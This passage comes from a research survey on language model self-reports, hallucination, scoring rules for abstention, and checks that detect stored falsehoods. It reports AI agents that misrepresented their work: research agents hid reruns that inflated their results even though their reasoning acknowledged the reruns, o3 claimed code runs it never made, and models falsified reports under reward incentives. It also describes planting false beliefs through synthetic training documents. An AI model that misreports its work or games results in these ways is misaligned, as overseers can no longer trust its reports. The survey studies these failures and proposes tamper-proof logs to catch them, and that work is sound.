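- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks models where in the text an injection occurred. It argues that their reports do not come from a direct link between the disturbance and the answer, though detecting an anomaly may be the first stage.

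These experiments make it plausible that some models have limited access to some of their internal states. That is far from being able to describe how they added two numbers. Even a simpler self-report can be uninformative, as with the tip-of-the-tongue replies, which did not correspond to the words a model could recognize.

### Research write-ups that left out the failures

Current agents have tools and usually did run some code, but they may misreport what the results mean, which can make their false accounts harder to spot than o3's. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. The target was the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen.

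Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after adjustment for training time, and Fable 5's method did not help, but both agents reported inflated gains. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing.

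The transcripts show that both models recognized this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up did not mention them at all. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups misled mainly by omission and were not directly untrue. A reader could confirm that the reported runs took place and still draw the wrong conclusion.

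### When a false report is deception

A false report is better called deception if the system has information that the report is false or misleading and produces it to serve some aim. In its research on scheming, OpenAI similarly defines covert actions as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". It is difficult to establish that a distortion was deliberate.

Nothing suggests that Haiku had an accurate account of its addition and withheld it, so "deception" does not fit that case. The o3 case is less clear. Its context contained no program output, so it had a reason not to claim that it had run a program. But some of o3's false claims gained it nothing. One user reported that o3 claimed to have needed a weekend to read documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. A person given the same task might have written that truthfully, so imitation of human text is a plausible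 explanation.

A model's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence of intent than its answer does. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that the reasoning frequently shows intentional deception when such requests are difficult, whereas an answer alone could also reflect hallucination or a wish to please the user. But reasoning is an imperfect guide to intent, because a model can act on a belief that it never writes down.

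Another approach is to change what the model expects to gain. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the system that grades the model rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed. The difference in behavior is

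gap = rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards completion − rate when the grader rewards honesty

For example, if the first copy falsified a report in 60% of trials and the second in 20%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. Honest mistakes should not depend on who rewards what, so a large gap suggests that the model is making false reports for a purpose.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one test, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In another, it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. On both tests, the gap was small early in training and large later. The situations are artificial, so the results don't show how often a released agent falsely reports finishing a job.

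By these standards, the research agents come closest to deception, since their own reasoning described the problem that their write-ups played down. Owen and Bye still leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. Repeating the task with a clear reward for disclosing every run could help settle this. If the agents then reported the reruns fully, it would be less likely that they had been confused about what the reruns meant.

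### Linking each claim to a record

A system can catch many false reports without determining whether the model meant to deceive. The software that runs the tools should log every action, with its input, output, time and whether it succeeded, and the model should not be able to edit the log. Each claim about an action must then cite a log entry. The system checks that the entry exists and that its result matches the claim, and removes or corrects any claim that fails.

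| Claim | Record to check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests and they passed" | The test output, dated after the last change to the code | Whether the tests cover the right things |
| "I read the whole document" | The pages that the software gave the model | Whether the model used them |
| "The new method raised the score" | All training runs, including any that the report omits | Whether the method caused the gain |
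| "I added the ones and carried the 1" | None | Whether the model used this method |

This check would have caught o3's imaginary Python session, because the log would have been empty. The research write-ups also need a check in the other direction, from the log to the report, to find relevant runs that the agent left out. That is harder to automate, because deciding which omissions matter takes judgment. None of these studies measured how many false reports such a system would catch.

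Readers should treat a model's explanation of its internal computation as a hypothesis. A tester can sometimes check it by changing the input. If a model attributes rejecting a loan application to the applicant's income, the tester can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. This test would not expose Haiku's false explanation, because carrying and the parallel routes both give 95. A reader can still use the explanation to check the sum, even though Haiku did not calculate it that way.

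## Guessing without saying so: test incentives and expressed uncertainty

A model that is unsure of an answer can say so, decline, or guess in the same tone it uses for facts it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

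Their explanation has two parts. The first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable, and the tests that developers use afterward reward guessing.

### Why training leads to invented birthdays

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. A model that has never seen the birthday can still learn that sentences about birthdays usually end with a date. Training rewards the model for matching such text, so it writes a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

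Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this by comparing two tasks: writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. In a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors, they show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

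V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday it is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which should be small after the first stage of training. If a model judges birthdays no better than chance, its error rate in judging is one half, so its error rate in writing must be close to 1.

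To estimate how many facts are like this, the researchers use an idea from Alan Turing. If many facts appear exactly once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and those appear many times in the data.

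Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones are usually mentioned in many places, so repetition does not fully explain hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The theorem applies only to models whose output matches the statistics of their training text. "Calibrated" refers to that match, not to the accuracy of the confidence a model states. The theorem also does not depend on whether statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, in this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, which would include true statements.

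Yona and colleagues summarize two other kinds of theorem. The first, from computability theory, shows that no computable model can verify every truth or learn every possible function. The second shows that reducing errors below a critical level requires drastically reducing the variety of what a model can say.

None of these results prevents a model from declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the simple counterexample of a program that answers from a calculator and a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it can answer very little. Its output looks nothing like ordinary text, so δ is large and the lower bound on errors no longer implies that it must make any. The computability result doesn't apply either, because it concerns a model that has to answer every question correctly, and this program declines most of them.

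### How tests reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up details.

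Two OpenAI models show this effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*. The last two columns show what the models would score per 100 questions if each error subtracted 1 or 3 points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
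|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy was not due to less knowledge.

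Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so a preference for guessing can plausibly end up in the product. The evidence for this is indirect, because the survey and the comparison show that tests reward guessing but not how many hallucinations result. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini.

### Putting a price on errors

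The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected value of an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and a guess with an 80% chance has one of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

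| Threshold | Cost of an error | Value of a 60% guess | Value of an 80% guess | Value of a 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

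Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add two suggestions for testing AI models this way. The first is to state the penalty in the question, because no single way of answering is best under every possible penalty. The second is to build penalties into benchmarks that developers already care about, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of creating another hallucination test that few people follow.

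Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that avoids guessing when a question states the penalty for an error may still guess when someone simply asks for a birthday. The scheme also sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know", so it gives no particular credit for a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn".

### Do models follow the stated rule?

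In the *Nature* paper, researchers tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucination. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. The table shows each model's score without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
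|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring included a stated penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score.

But most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the check still helped all four, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, because they adjusted to it. Even without the check, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

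The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Small open models follow the scoring rule much less closely. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the higher rate doesn't show that the models were following the rule. Without the line, a higher threshold made the models decline slightly less often.

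A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions of this kind on 40% of the questions. A model can therefore abstain more often because of the prompt's wording, much as permission to say "I don't know" changed the labels in the rephrasing tests.

Moon also removed the need for the models to judge their own confidence. Each prompt contained a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, so the model only had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly when the rule requires it, the models averaged 0.037. A model that responded gradually would also score well below 1, but these models barely responded to the threshold. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this was a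 failure of control, because the prompt already supplied the information that monitoring would provide.

People are much better at this. In a study published in 1996, psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith let participants skip general-knowledge questions. Participants gave the answers they felt sure of and withheld most of the others, which made their reports more accurate but less complete. When the penalty for errors increased, they withheld more.

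Ordinary software, rather than the model, could decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence score with the threshold. The software will never answer more questions when the threshold rises, which makes it more consistent than the models Moon tested. In Moon's experiment, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But the confidence scores needed adjusting on questions with known answers. When Moon adjusted them on one set of questions and used them on another, the software did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.75.

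Training a model to follow the rule is hard. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at two thresholds, but it did not follow others consistently. When trained at four, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose but still failed a test that Moon had set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which aims to train one model to follow any threshold, cites an argument that this is impossible because a model's limited capacity prevents it from optimizing for every penalty at once. If the argument is right, it weakens Kalai and colleagues' hope that one model could be best at all stated thresholds.

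Even a model that follows a scoring rule perfectly can still misjudge its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model's estimate of that chance is accurate.

### What declining costs

Yona and colleagues argue that this second problem is more fundamental. They think models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, not by getting better at telling which facts they know. They conjecture that models may never perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones, in which case declining to answer will always mean withholding some right answers.

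Their simulation, mentioned in the first section, measures that loss. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 75% of them right, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to get higher scores than wrong ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.71. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated, so poor calibration could not have caused the losses.

If the results are scaled down to 1,000 questions, the model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. To cut the wrong answers to 50, or 5% of all questions, it has to decline to answer whenever its score is below a certain level. This removes 200 wrong answers but also 390 of the 750 right ones (52%). The model then answers only 410 questions, and about 12% of those answers are still wrong.

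| AUROC of the confidence score | Right answers lost when errors fall from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Less than 5% |

Yona and colleagues found no published method that comes close to an AUROC of 0.95 on questions that depend on detailed knowledge. The number of right answers lost depends on how the simulated scores are distributed, so a real model with the same AUROC could lose more or fewer. Still, results on a revised version of SimpleQA fit the same general pattern. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, the more cautious ones lost right answers, and none combined high accuracy with few errors.

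### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A model can give an answer and say how sure it is instead of declining. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Declining all 100 avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. If the model gives each answer with a suitable hedge, the reader gets the 60 right answers and a reason to check all 100. This is why Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations.

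They call the goal faithful uncertainty and measure it by comparing two numbers. The first, c, is the model's internal confidence, estimated by asking the question many times and taking the share of answers that do not contradict the one it gave. The second, d, is how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, judging only from its wording. Another language model estimates d. For a single claim, the score is

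faithfulness = 1 − |d − c|

Suppose a model gives someone's birth year as 1961, but four of ten repeated answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.6. If the answer is "He was born in 1961", a reader might put the chance that it's right at 0.95, and the score is 0.65. If the answer is "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" and the reader puts the chance at 0.6, the score is 1.

A model that always sounded sure would score well on this measure if it usually was sure. Yona and colleagues therefore prefer an average that weights each level of confidence equally. On that average, 0.5 means the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

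The new definition doesn't reduce the number of mistakes a model makes, and somebody who needs the right birthday still doesn't have it, so one could object that it only redefines the problem. Yona and colleagues don't address this objection directly, but their paper contains a reply. The definition sets a target that current models have yet to meet, because a blanket hedge does not count and the models mostly fail to match their wording to their confidence in each answer. This target is also more realistic than removing every error, because the wording has to match something inside the model instead of the outside world. Yona and colleagues also want developers to keep adding knowledge.

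This answer is good but incomplete. The benefit depends on readers noticing the hedge and checking the claim, and Yona and colleagues do not test whether readers do this. They do consider that people may prefer decisive answers, and suggest attaching a warning only to the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code.

Faithful wording cannot remove confident mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times out of ten, its confidence is 1, so a faithful answer states the year without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and still count them as hallucinations. Simhi and colleagues found that they are common even when a model has the right answer stored. Correcting them requires better knowledge or evidence from outside the model.

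Teaching a model to hedge is also difficult because a fixed set of training examples goes out of date whenever the model learns something. One way around this is to update the training targets as the model changes, as Fu and colleagues did when training self-judgment.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Some newer benchmarks do penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience*, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. This matches the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5.

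When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, with an index of 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part:

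hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

Right answers do not appear in the formula, so a model can have a high rate and make few errors. Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 40 | 50 | −30 | 44% |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of model B but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often it gives users a wrong one.

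Even specialist reports misdefine the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. This definition can't be right, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The rate applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

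The same arithmetic makes Fable 5.1's results less reassuring than its accuracy suggests. It got 67% of the questions right and scored 43 on the index, so it must have answered about 24% wrongly, which is nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 1%, so it must decline almost everything it can't answer. Neither model's hallucination rate is much use without its accuracy.

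### HalluHard and longer conversations

AA-Omniscience uses separate questions with short answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations, where an early error can lead to others. The conversations start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judging system then searches the web for evidence and reads the sources it finds.

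In the benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a second model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. The best system tested in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are better evidence that search reduces hallucination than of how often today's models hallucinate.

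HalluHard's rates cannot be compared with AA-Omniscience's because HalluHard checks whether evidence supports what the model asserts, while AA-Omniscience leaves out every question the model got right. A search tool also changes how an unsure model should respond, since the model can look for the answer before choosing between guessing and declining.

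## Stored falsehoods: a test of which checks catch which errors

A model whose wording matches its confidence will still give a false answer without hedging when its confidence in that answer is high. The falsehood may be a common misconception the model learned during training, or a mistake that many web pages copied from one another. Such stored falsehoods are hard to detect because the model produces them the same way it produces facts.

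### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Researchers rarely know which falsehoods a model picked up in training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by planting falsehoods themselves. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents set in a world where the claim is true, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents imitated textbooks, news articles and academic papers. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

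The trained models used most of the false claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Telling a model that its recent training contained something false, and that it should reason from first principles, made only a slight difference. Four rounds of argument with a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, usually failed to make the trained model abandon a claim. Longer reasoning had almost no effect in a separate test with Qwen3-32B. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still ended with 450°F. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

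The plausibility of a falsehood affected whether a check caught it. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A stricter kind of probe, tested on a smaller model, caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news events. These models were trained heavily on a single claim, so the experiment doesn't show how firmly a model holds a misconception it picked up by accident.

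### Errors that repeat every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for naturally occurring errors with the same symptom. They had each model answer each question once with its most probable tokens and 15 times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

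The table shows how well several checks separated each type of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Check | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
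| The same probe plus one of a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for having no spread. The drops for P(True) and the probe are more informative, since neither was used to select the errors. Kim and colleagues likewise note that uncertainty signals in a model's output are least useful for detecting confident errors.

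A model can repeat an error without having stored a falsehood. Simhi and colleagues found that a model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one.

On hard questions, agreement between a model's answers can be a poor sign that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Some of the agreement came from the model favoring certain positions in the list of options. GPT-4.1 answered without step-by-step reasoning. When a smaller version used such reasoning, its error rate in high-agreement cases fell from 39% to 28%.

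### The DECK grid

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) predicts which checks will miss which errors. It sorts errors by whether the answer repeats across samples and whether the model gave its tokens high probability. The four combinations are called Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted.

The table shows an invented example for each cell, in which a model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. The correct year is 1931.

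| Cell | Five sampled answers | Token confidence | Checks that should catch it | Checks that should miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 1913, 1913, 1913, 1913, 1913 | High | Independent judge | Consistency, token probabilities |
| Knotted | 1924, 1924, 1924, 1924, 1924 | Low | Token probabilities, judge | Consistency |
| Drift | 1913, 1927, 1908, 1940, 1922 | High | Consistency, judge | Token probabilities |
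| Confabulation | 1899, 1935, 1917, 1928, 1904 | Low | All three | None |

A stored falsehood belongs in the Entrenched cell. "Confabulation" here means nearly what Farquhar and colleagues meant by it, but covers only answers with low token confidence.

Drift can occur because the score may cover the whole sentence rather than just the year. A model can't give a high probability to five different years, but if the year has a probability of 0.3 and the nine other tokens have 0.99 each, the average is still 0.92. A Knotted error can arise when the model puts most of its probability on one year but splits it between many ways of phrasing the answer.

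### Three ways to produce a score

Semantic entropy rises as the sampled answers spread over more meanings. Five different years give a score of ln 5, or about 1.61, while four matching answers and one different answer give 0.50. Five answers of 1913 give 0, as would five answers of 1931.

In P(True), the model judges its own answer alongside other answers it generated. When an error is entrenched, the other answers repeat it, and the model judges it using the same weights that produced it.

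A judge is a language model that reads the question and the answer and rates the answer on a fixed scale. It can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer, and it doesn't need access to that model's probabilities. The judge's own knowledge limits how accurate its rating can be.

### What the checks caught

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four sets. TriviaQA contains general trivia, PopQA asks about both famous and obscure subjects, HaluEval contains questions selected to test for hallucination, and the questions from SelfAware have no known answer. The study compared 15 scores. Six were based on consistency across five sampled answers, five were based on token probabilities, and four were given by judges: the model that gave the answer, the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

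The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each type, in the order consistency / token probabilities / judge.

| Question set | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.63 |
| PopQA | 0.67 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| HaluEval | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
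| SelfAware | 0.59 / 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.51 / 0.53 |

No type of check was best everywhere. For each type, Chauhan picked the best score using the same questions that the table reports results on, which makes every type look slightly better than it is.

On TriviaQA, the best AUROC scores were 0.79–0.84 for Llama and 0.65–0.68 for GPT-4o. Chauhan takes this as a sign that more of a larger model's errors are entrenched. But on PopQA, consistency and token probabilities worked better on GPT-4o than on Llama. The grading may explain part of the TriviaQA gap. An answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer almost word for word, so a correct answer phrased differently counted as an error. GPT-4o had only 98 errors, so even a few mislabeled answers could noticeably lower its AUROC.

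The judges' results support the prediction that independence matters. A model judging its own answers was the worst of the four judges in six of the nine combinations outside SelfAware, and the best in only one. On TriviaQA, Llama scored 0.67 when judging its own answers, while the other three models scored 0.83–0.84 on the same answers.

### Which tests could have failed

Some of the grid's predictions are true by definition. Chauhan uses a consistency score and a token score to sort errors into cells. If the scores disagree about an error, it must fall in Drift or Knotted, so finding disagreements in those cells is not evidence for the grid, as Chauhan acknowledges.

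The sorting doesn't use the judge's rating, so the rating provides a more independent test. For Llama on PopQA, 72% of the errors on which the consistency check and the judge disagreed were in the two cells with repeated answers. The consistency check misses every error in those cells by definition, so the judge caught these. For GPT-4o on the same questions, 70% of the disagreements were in the Confabulation cell, where the consistency check flags every error. Chauhan counts this as support for the grid, but it means that the judge, in this case Llama, missed errors that the consistency check caught.

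Another test uses labels that come with the questions and mark each subject as famous or obscure. Chauhan predicted that answers about famous subjects would mostly be classified as Entrenched and answers about obscure ones as Confabulation. These were the most common classifications for all three models. But the test included right answers as well as wrong ones, and a model that knows a fact also repeats it with high probability. The 87% of Llama's answers about famous subjects that were classified as Entrenched may therefore include many correct ones. There were also only 45 questions about famous subjects.

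The same test classified 62–72% of the answers to unanswerable questions as Entrenched. For GPT-4o and Gemini, though, the selected consistency score was 0 for every answer, which put all of them on the "consistent" side of the threshold. The results for those two models therefore depend only on token confidence.

### Collapse on unanswerable questions

On SelfAware, no score had an AUROC above 0.59. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores were below 0.5, and P(True) fell from 0.68 on TriviaQA to 0.33. Combining scores didn't help much. Chauhan's explanation is that the models confidently repeat an invented answer, and the judges don't know the answer either.

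The grading probably exaggerates the collapse. An answer passed only if it matched a list of phrases such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer". A reply saying that experts still disagree could therefore count as a "confident fabrication", even though a judge might reasonably rate it highly. Only 36 to 60 of each model's 500 answers passed, so the AUROCs are also imprecise.

Chauhan then looked for a signal in Llama's activations, using a probe trained on TriviaQA. At the last of 32 layers, the probe scored 0.74 on other TriviaQA questions but 0.43 on SelfAware, which is no better than chance. On SelfAware it scored 0.63 at layer 8, 0.47 at layer 16 and 0.61 at layer 24. After a correction for testing four layers, only the layer 8 result was distinguishable from chance, and barely so. The activations may therefore contain some information that the other scores miss, but too little for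 a usable detector.

Chauhan recommends screening out unanswerable questions before scoring any answers, so that the system can search or decline. The premise check described earlier is meant to do this.

All three models are well behind current ones, so the exact values are a poor guide to today's systems. The study also covers only short answers. Longer answers, such as biographies, can contain both an entrenched claim and a date that changes with every attempt. Farquhar and colleagues handled this by splitting 21 biographies into 150 claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and sampling three new answers to each question. Chauhan also proposes applying the grid to individual claims, but has not tested this.

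### When a second model helps

A second model can expose a stored falsehood if it hasn't stored the same one. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is why adding a probe of a second model improved detection in Tan and colleagues' experiment. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a simpler signal, based on how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On a multiple-choice exam, this signal detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 model pairs.

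Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

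These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because they measure different things. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors. A second model answers 80 of those questions correctly and gives the first model's wrong answer to 12 of the other 20. The second model repeats only 12% of the first one's errors, yet the two agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. Comparing their answers would expose 88 of the errors, but on the other 12 questions their agreement would look like confirmation.

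Adding more models doesn't solve this. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The judges had to decide how one sentence relates to another, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people,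 so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Choosing a second model from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of false claims that both accept is

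p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

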